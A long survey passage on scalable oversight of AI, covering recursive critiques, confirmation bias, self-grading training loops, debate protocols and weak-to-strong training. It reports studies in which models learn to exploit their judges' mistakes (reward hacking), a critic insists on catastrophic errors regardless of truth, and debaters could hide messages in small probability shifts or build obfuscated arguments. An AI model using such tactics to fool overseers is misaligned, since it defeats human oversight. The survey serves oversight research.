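If an assistant criticises an agent's work, someone still has to judge the criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that this remains true at every further level of critique. For example, a critique of a long mathematical proof already points to the steps that matter.

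In their procedure, two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers and gives a verdict, which may differ from both. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques. Unlike opponents in a debate, the critics do not have to disagree.

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and randomly assigned them to different levels. They used five tasks of 64 questions each, taken from Chinese exams. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for second-level critiques and 94% for third-level critiques. In English reading, the only other task with a third level, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%.

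However, a second-level critique takes about as much work as five answers, counting the two answers and two critiques it relies on. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote of five people who answered the question independently.

| Task | One answer | Vote of five answers | One critique | One second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
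| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

On average, second-level critiques beat single answers by 16 percentage points but beat the vote by only 4.5, so most of the improvement could have come from asking more people. On the visual puzzles, the remaining advantage was one question out of 64. In mathematics, the advantage was larger and persisted at the third level, where critics were right 94% of the time and a vote of seven answers was right 86% of the time.

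In mathematics, the second-level critics were right more often than a vote among the four verdicts they saw, which would have been right 81% of the time. But their accuracy does not show that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because they had more of other people's work to read, including the original answers. The time each task took is more direct evidence of its difficulty. In English reading, the time fell from 18 minutes for an answer to 14 for a third-level critique, while in mathematics it stayed at about 14 to 15 minutes.

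### People judging critiques written by AI

Wen and colleagues then let two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 72 billion parameters) write the answers and all the critiques except the last. They chose harder mathematics questions and a test for students of English, on which the models did better than the annotators. The table shows how many of the 64 questions people got right, calculated from the published percentages.

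| Task and model | People alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging second-level AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, 7B | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, 72B | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

In mathematics with the larger model, accuracy rose to 70.3% at the second level of critique and fell to 65.6% at the third, a difference of three questions. Even if three questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in four. Accuracy also fell at the third level in two of the other three settings, but in English with the larger model it rose by five questions. Across all four settings, people got 159 questions right at the first level, 165 at the second and 164 at the third. The data therefore show that improvement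 stopped after the second level, but not that a third level does harm.

It makes sense that improvement would stop, because the AI critiques were hardly more accurate than the answers they examined. In mathematics, the larger model's answers were right 63% of the time, its critiques 62% and its second-level critiques 64%. By the third level, people had more to read but probably little new information. In the experiments without AI, each level of critics had been more accurate than the one before.

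People can also be compared with a baseline of always adopting one of the AI's two latest verdicts at random. On average, people did 5.3 percentage points better than this baseline at the first and second levels, but only 2.2 points better at the third. Wen and colleagues write that people consistently beat the AI's previous verdicts, although in two of the twelve comparisons they did slightly worse.

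The choice of questions also limits what the experiment can show. Wen and colleagues removed every question that the models always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, a second attempt had some chance of contradicting a wrong answer. If a model is right half the time on a question, two independent attempts include at least one right answer 75% of the time, and the critic may only have to recognise it. If the model always makes the same mistake, more attempts will not reveal it. Such correlated errors matter most for oversight, and the experiment excluded the clearest cases of them.

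### AI models judging their own critiques

When AI models filled every role, critiques at all levels were mostly no more accurate than the first answers. Wen and colleagues then looked only at difficult questions, those a model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts but less than 70% of the time. On the difficult mathematics questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 31.7% for answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the first, second and third levels of critique. On difficult questions about common misconceptions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 24.7% for answers to 40.0% at the first level, then fell to 34.7% at the second and rose to 37.3% at the third.

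Some of the gain from the first critique probably comes from selecting questions whose first answers were unusually bad, since almost any new attempt at those questions would look better. On yes-or-no questions, the selected answers were right only 26% of the time for Qwen and 31% for Gemma, so random guessing would have done better.

The most informative result for the chain model is that a critic's accuracy depended on whether the answers it received were right. When both second-level critiques were right, a third-level Qwen critic was right 98.9% of the time. When they disagreed, it was right 52.3% of the time, and when both were wrong, only 1.3%. Gemma's first-level critics recovered from two wrong answers in 13.6% of cases, but its third-level critics did so in only 2.7%.

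We can put these numbers into the formula for networks in which every claim has two reasons. Qwen's rates are close to α = 1 when both inputs are right, β = 0 when both are wrong and ε = 1/2 when only one is right. For these values, a level whose inputs are right with probability p produces a right answer with probability

p² + p(1 − p) = p.

Adding levels never changes the accuracy. With Qwen's actual rates, a level whose inputs are 35% accurate would reach about 36.5%, and reaching 70% would take roughly 35 levels. Even this assumes that the two inputs make independent mistakes and that the rates stay the same at every level. To improve such a chain quickly, a critic must either do clearly better than chance when its inputs disagree or find mistakes that both inputs made.

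### Confirmation bias in overseers

People who judge an AI system usually have some idea of how good it is. If they expect it to be right, they may look for evidence that confirms its answers and pay too little attention to evidence against them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who knew that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

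In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to an AI model. But the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly, so participants would have done better to accept everything it said. Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both sides. This did not clearly raise their overall accuracy, but they were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong.

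In the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work on 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an AI-written answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written research questions. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, and the AI answers were again right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

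Recchia and colleagues suggest that people's confidence grew whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and checking them may make the conclusion seem more credible. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answers were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

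These results also cast doubt on an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were right less often when they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. Some of the success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseer knows.

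The studies used two-choice questions and models from 2023, and experts thought that only about 40% of the AI-written research questions were likely to help, so better assistance might have produced better results. But the bias matters particularly in a chain of oversight, where each overseer knows that an earlier one has approved the system. An overseer who trusts that approval will keep both correct verdicts and mistakes, which pushes α towards 1 and β towards 0. Recchia and colleagues point out that this can happen even when people do not see the model's answer, since they may guess it.

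### When a model trains on its own verdicts

A developer can also let a single model do the work, judge it and learn from its own judgments. This corresponds to the circular option in Agrippa's trilemma. It saves much human labour, but the model's mistakes as a judge then shape its next version.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small language models this way on school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. Training raised the share of its answers that it accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

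Other judges made many of the same mistakes. A panel of three models from different companies unanimously accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers before training and 55% after. The model had learned to make mistakes that convinced AI judges in general.

The gap between approval and accuracy cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers, because a judge that approves every answer is mistaken only about the wrong ones. Zhou had kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it started with about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points. This kind of loop is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks its developers most want it to improve on.

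Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers if it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false approval rate is at most its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. But this remedy loses the advantage that recursive reward modeling was meant to provide, because a judge that must solve the problem itself is no longer doing something easier than the original task.

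### Separating a judge from its checker

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang et al., 2026) used a self-grading loop to train the judge itself. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning and decides "yes" or "no" for each criterion. A copy of the same model then scores the quality of this reasoning, and that score is the judge's only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's updated weights.

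In one version, the checker also answered a list of questions with "yes" or "no", and its reward was the share of "yes" answers. This created a shortcut. Training that made the judge more likely to write "yes" also made the checker more likely to write it, because they were the same model. Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score as

S = aU + bB + noise,

where U is the real quality of the reasoning and B is the tendency to say "yes". The loop can raise S through either one. During training, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge's accuracy on test questions stayed at 73%.

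Liu and colleagues addressed this by giving the two roles different answer formats. The judge still wrote "yes" or "no", but the checker gave a score from 0 to 4. With this change, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 72% to 79%. They do not claim that this removes every shortcut. The two roles also still share all their weights, so they can miss the same errors.

Sharing weights had advantages too. The judge improved by only about 2 percentage points on a set of difficult criteria with a checker frozen in its original state, compared with 13 for the shared version. A separate, larger checker produced almost the same gain on these criteria and better results than the shared version on two other tests, but it made the judge worse than the untrained model at evaluating medical answers.

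### When to stop the loop

Even with separate formats, the loop eventually went wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to verify the correct judgments for 100 examples, which they used to decide when to stop but never as a reward. Every ten steps, they calculated

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on these examples and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its four-point range. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and the error in a difference can be as large as both errors combined. The rule is to keep the version with the highest V.

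For a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B, V peaked at about step 130 of 200. The table shows the share of correct judgments on several tests.

| Test | Before training | Version kept by the rule | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria used for the rule | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for similar tasks | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
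| Professional work | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Someone who watched only the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria would have continued training to the end. By then, the judge was worse than the untrained model at applying all the criteria and at judging professional work. The checker had begun making larger errors after about step 130, which is why V fell while A was still rising.

The rule is not very precise. At its peak, V was 0.742 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.797), which implies that the checker was still wrong by about one point on its 0-to-4 scale. For a larger model with 27 billion parameters, stopping mattered less, and its ability to choose the better of two answers improved slightly after the recommended stopping point. The rule also needs people who can reliably judge the 100 examples. If the task is too hard for them, they cannot tell when the loop has started to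 fail.

The gains on the other tests are better evidence that the judge improved, because Liu and colleagues used the difficult criteria to choose the final version. Many studies of self-improving AI lack such evidence. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to select it, and only 22% tested the results of at least two repeated runs of the whole loop. They add that new tasks are not enough if the final grader makes the same systematic mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved the improvement process itself, only four compared an earlier and a later version of the process from the same starting point and with the same budget.

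## Debate and arguments too long to check

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems argue against each other, and a human judge rewards whichever gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum and is meant for training. Once a system has learned to give answers that survive an opponent's attacks, people can use its first answer without holding a debate.

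### One path through the tree

A large argument has the shape of a tree. The conclusion rests on several subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, and so on down to statements simple enough for a person to check. In a debate, the *claimant* defends the conclusion and the *challenger* attacks it. At each level, the claimant commits to an answer for every subclaim and the challenger disputes one of them. The debate continues only on that subclaim until it reaches a single simple statement, which is the only one the judge checks.

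Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the claimant says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The claimant must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. At least one count is wrong, so the challenger disputes a wrong one, and the claimant has to split that half of the range again.

| Range in dispute | Primes | Claimant's number |
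|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The judge now only has to check whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so the claimant loses. This took six splits, and a range of a million numbers would take about twenty.

If the total is false, at least one of its parts must also be false, so a challenger who can recognise false parts will follow the error to the bottom of the tree. If the total is correct, the claimant can give true numbers at every split and no challenge succeeds. A single path is good evidence about the whole tree because an opponent chose it as the weakest. A random path would have shown very little, since the claimant was right about 99 of the 100 numbers.

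In theory, a judge with modest computing power can use such debates to settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge also needs to read very little of the transcript. But the original proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

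The judge's verdict at the bottom determines the verdict at the top, however many levels lie between them. In the chain model, this is the extreme case α = 1 and β = 0, where the influence of the ground never fades. If the judge errs at random in 1% of checks, the debate reaches the wrong verdict 1% of the time, whether it has three levels or thirty.

Fixed mistakes are more dangerous, because the debaters can steer towards them. If the judge takes 91 for a prime, as many people would, a claimant who knows this can put the extra prime there, and the false total of 26 stands. A dishonest challenger can likewise lead the debate to a true statement that the judge wrongly rejects. Suppose the judge always rejects one true statement in a thousand, scattered at random. A tree with ten halvings has 1,024 statements at the bottom, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is a true statement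 the judge rejects. With twenty halvings, it is practically certain.

Irving and colleagues also describe questions where every step can pass the judge's check but the conclusion is still misleading. When the claimant must predict a process that involves chance, it can choose how each chance event turns out so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. They leave open how to design a natural debate for such questions.

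### A flaw that neither side can find

The challenger in the prime example could tell which half of the range contained the error, but a challenger can't always locate the error. For *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano organised debates between people about physics problems, with rules for moving from a claim to one of its subclaims. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but the honest side couldn't find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

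Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can factor such numbers in a feasible time. A dishonest claimant argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore has no prime factors. At least one of these claims is false, but a challenger has no known feasible way to tell reliably which one to attack, because that ability could be used to find the factors.

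Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps and exactly one is false. If the challenger cannot tell which, it may as well pick a step at random for the judge to check, and the false conclusion will survive 99% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 90 different steps, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false statement F, the claimant picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. The claimant can split each claim again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, one of which is false, and even the claimant does not know which. John Post used nearly the same trick to build an endless chain of reasons for any claim.

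This differs from the ordinary accumulation of random errors. If 100 independent steps are each 99% reliable, they all succeed 37% of the time, and more careful work raises that figure. In the obfuscated argument, each step also has a 99% chance of being true as far as anyone can tell, but the conclusion is certainly false, because the claimant started with a falsehood and divided the doubt about it among the steps. Lengthening the argument to a thousand steps would make each one look safer, with an apparent 99.9% chance of being true, but the conclusion would still be false. Multiplying the probabilities would still give 37%, but only by assuming that the steps fail independently.

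The judge cannot just believe a challenger who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can make the same complaint about a correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is correct. The honest side may have a good sense that the other argument approaches the problem in a suspicious way, but this sense often comes from experience with many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

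Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they give no success rates and did not systematically test whether other experts would find the flaws. They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, one can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They expect the same difficulty in iterated amplification, where a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. People can't always tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it.

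### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented one remedy in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Instead of using a tree, the claimant writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. If there are 100 steps, the challenger checks up to 100 to find a bad one, and the judge checks only the step the challenger points to. No step depends on unwritten work, so any error is in a step the challenger can read. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

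Another version covers questions on which human judgments vary. The claimant states the probability of each outcome at each step, and the debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither controls, to pick the outcome. If the challenger disputes a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated human judgments and compares the estimate with the claimant's figure. The number of judgments needed grows with the square of K, which measures how far small shifts in those judgments could move the final result. Even for K = 1, the constants in the proof require millions of judgments, so the theorem shows how this number grows but does not provide a practical procedure.

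The more basic limitation is the length of the arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a short route of its own, while a version that people can follow is too long even for the system to write out. Debate was supposed to avoid this problem by following only one path through the tree of arguments.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

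Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the tree but no longer ask anyone to find the flaw. They first published the method in June 2025, and the version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. A *prover* answers the question and defends the answer. An *estimator* only has to say how probable the subclaims are. Each round goes as follows:

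1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. These imply a probability for the current claim.
3. The prover has bet that the estimator's earlier probability for this claim was too high or too low. It wins or loses in proportion to the difference between the two.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, ideally where the estimator is most wrong, and the next round is about that.

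In the last round, human judgment replaces the implied probability. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which on average increases with the estimator's agreement with the prover's answer.

In the earlier argument with 100 steps, now arranged in ten groups of ten, the estimator knows that the conclusion is false and that one step is wrong, but not which. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0%, each group 90% and each step 99%. These numbers are consistent with one another, so the prover gains nothing in the upper rounds. If the prover bets in the bottom round that 99% is too low for some step, it has a 99% chance of winning 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, which averages to zero. The hidden flaw no longer helps the prover, because the prover doesn't know where it is either.

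The same freedom could help a dishonest estimator. If the conclusion is true and depends on all 100 steps, the estimator can call it certainly false by taking only one percentage point off each step, and the honest prover can gain very little by exposing an error that small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is only 4.

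The guarantee has two parts. Let the tree have d levels, with q subclaims per split. Suppose that on all but a share γ of questions the prover can answer every subclaim, and that on all but a share γ the splits are ρ-stable. Then an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average on all but 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does. On the other side, for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

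P(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin. Wrong answers therefore lower the prover's best possible payoff. If training reaches a point where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy, with the estimator responding to the prover, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

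These error terms must be very small. To guarantee more than 95% correct answers, ε has to be 1%. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each of the two conditions can then fail on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, or one in 25,600, and η can be no larger than that. The bound on the estimator's computing power grows with 1/η² and with q·2³ᑫ, so raising q, the number of subclaims per split, from two to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one.

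With an unstable argument, the prover loses on average even if the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. False answers lose even without stability, which is needed only for true answers to win. A prover that can give either a stable or an unstable argument has a reason to give the stable one. Mathematical proofs may have no stable version because every step is essential. The researchers therefore suggest checking proofs with a program such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

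### How many checks a sensitive argument needs

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, simplified the method and showed how far it can go. In their version, the claimant labels each subclaim true or false. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these labels, and if the result is above ρ, the claimant loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

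Suppose a conclusion is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. The challenger can pick one of the 66 at random, without working out which papers are sound, and find a false answer at least a quarter of the time. If the claimant had said that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single wrong answer could change the result, and a random pick might find it only one time in fifty.

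A debate with d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so 191 debates give at least a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking everything would mean judging 99³, or 970,299, statements. The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not only on average, and because following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

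This analysis assumes that the judge is always right about the last statement, but repeated debates give a fallible judge many chances to go wrong. If one lost debate is enough to reject an answer, a judge who errs at random in 1% of checks would reject a correct answer in 85% of series of 191 debates. One could instead compare the share of lost debates, but this would be about 1% for a correct answer and possibly only 2.5% for a false one. The judge's error rate therefore needs to be well below 1/ρᵈ, which becomes harder to achieve with every level.

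Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for judgments. When the statements at the bottom are all different, being right 95% of the time takes at least 0.9ρᵈ judgments. For the argument with 100 essential steps, that is 90 checks, the same number that a blind search needed for a 90% chance of finding the flaw. Better rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The protocol would have to exploit some knowledge of how human judgment works, and Li and colleagues doubt that the known mathematical methods for doing this carry over to people.

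### Correct verdicts and misleading transcripts

A debater can usually support a correct answer with many different true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine how an AI system could use this freedom. They use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the claimant states a probability for every step. Because the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, the claimant can shift its probabilities slightly to convey something about a matter the judge never asked about.

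In their model, the information conveyed grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A shift half as large then needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Small shifts do not affect who wins, so training the system to win would not discourage them. In a chain of oversight, an overseer who reached the right verdict may still carry a slanted impression from the debate into later judgments.

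Holland and colleagues suggest that the challenger should also look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves less room for such shifts but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that a transcript contains no hidden messages. Their measure covers the information available to the judge, but not whether real people would notice it or be influenced by it.

### Experiments with one level of argument

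Irving and colleagues tested a very simple form of debate in 2018. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to commit to a digit in advance, but only 74.4% when its opponent did not.

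Experiments with language gave mixed results, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) review in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, people debated questions about long texts in one or two turns, and judges did not become significantly more accurate. In a 2023 experiment, debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024, one group reported gains when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, and another group had less consistent results when the debaters and judge had the same information.

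Several of these experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that judges did worse with a consultant told to defend the wrong answer half the time than with debate. This is an easy baseline to beat, because no opposing debater challenges the consultant when it is wrong. Also in 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. Its debaters argued assigned sides on questions with two possible answers.

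Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested current models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 met that level when judging Opus 4.6.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using only the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. It saw only the solution in one set-up, and in the other it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model being trained. This second copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train a third model directly.

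| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, but the results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge could tell right from wrong solutions for much longer. This stability would be valuable to developers who don't have the correct answers, since they cannot tell when to stop training. However, the version with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of its training on solutions, which may partly explain the stability.

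In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In a summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic error. They mostly don't mind if a critic lies, because people will use only the first answer, but they count this behaviour among the main problems left to solve. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic in an extra round made up for this.

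### Experiments with deeper trees

In all these experiments, the debaters argued about one answer and did not work down through subclaims. Only two of the experiments described here went more than one level deep. One was the series of human debates in which Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments. In the other, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models with prover-estimator debate. Neither experiment measured how the accuracy of the final verdict changes with depth.

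Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the researchers later tried models with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger model, rather than a person, judged the claims at the bottom of the tree. The estimator trained on every round of debates and the prover on every fifth, for up to 100 rounds in the main experiment.

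Neither of them learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn, and they argue that the models' small size does not fully explain it. Their evidence does not clearly separate the two explanations, because a model that cannot split a question sensibly never reaches the situation the theory describes. They kept the trees shallow to save computing power and did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it is still unknown whether prover-estimator debate stops obfuscation in practice.

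## Training each model on labels from a weaker one

In *weak-to-strong training*, a weak model labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and a strong model trains on these labels. Amplification, critiques and debate try to improve the overseer's judgment, whereas this method relies on the strong model to learn the task well despite the overseer's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a way to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with the weak model standing in for the people.

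A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it may already know how to do the task from its original training on text, in which case the labels only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that strong models did better than their weaker teachers in almost every setting they tried.

### How much of the gap a student recovers

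They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the small model GPT-2 to teach Qwen-14B to recognise correct answers to science questions. The teacher was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of 28.7 percentage points, a PGR of 46%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have a PGR of 0, and a student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative one. Measuring PGR requires correct labels, so it is only possible on tasks where someone already knows the answers.

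Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker, but close to none of it with the smallest teachers. In the third task, which was the closest to real oversight, models predicted which chatbot answers people would prefer, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

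### The first chains of students

The chess results suggested that several small steps might work better than one big one. Burns and colleagues tested this with a method they call *bootstrapping*, in which each model labelled puzzles for the next, slightly larger one, with two intermediate models before the largest. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, however, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

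Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because chess was the only task on which PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student grew. But that may not be the whole explanation, since chaining should help even if PGR is the same for every gap. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and three successively larger students have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. If each student recovers half of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling, the chain reaches 65%, then 72.5% and finally 81.25%. The largest student would reach only 75% by learning directly from the first teacher. The benefit is smaller when PGR is low. With a PGR of 10%, the chain reaches 65.6% and the single step 63%.

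One possible reason for the disappointing results is that a student makes a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. The mistakes that survive a round of training are probably ones that large language models copy easily, so the next student, also a large language model, is likely to copy them too.

### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. The filter is a small neural network that estimates whether an answer is right. Its input is the state of the teacher's last layer at the end of the answer, which for the smallest Qwen3 model is a list of 1,024 numbers. To train the filter, the researchers had the teacher answer questions with known answers and marked each attempt right or wrong. The filter then scored the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student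 trained only on those with the highest scores.

The known answers can come from a different test. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, about 98% of the answers the filter kept were right. They trained eight students this way, using two teachers. Five did about as well as students trained on correct answers, one did significantly better, and two did significantly worse.

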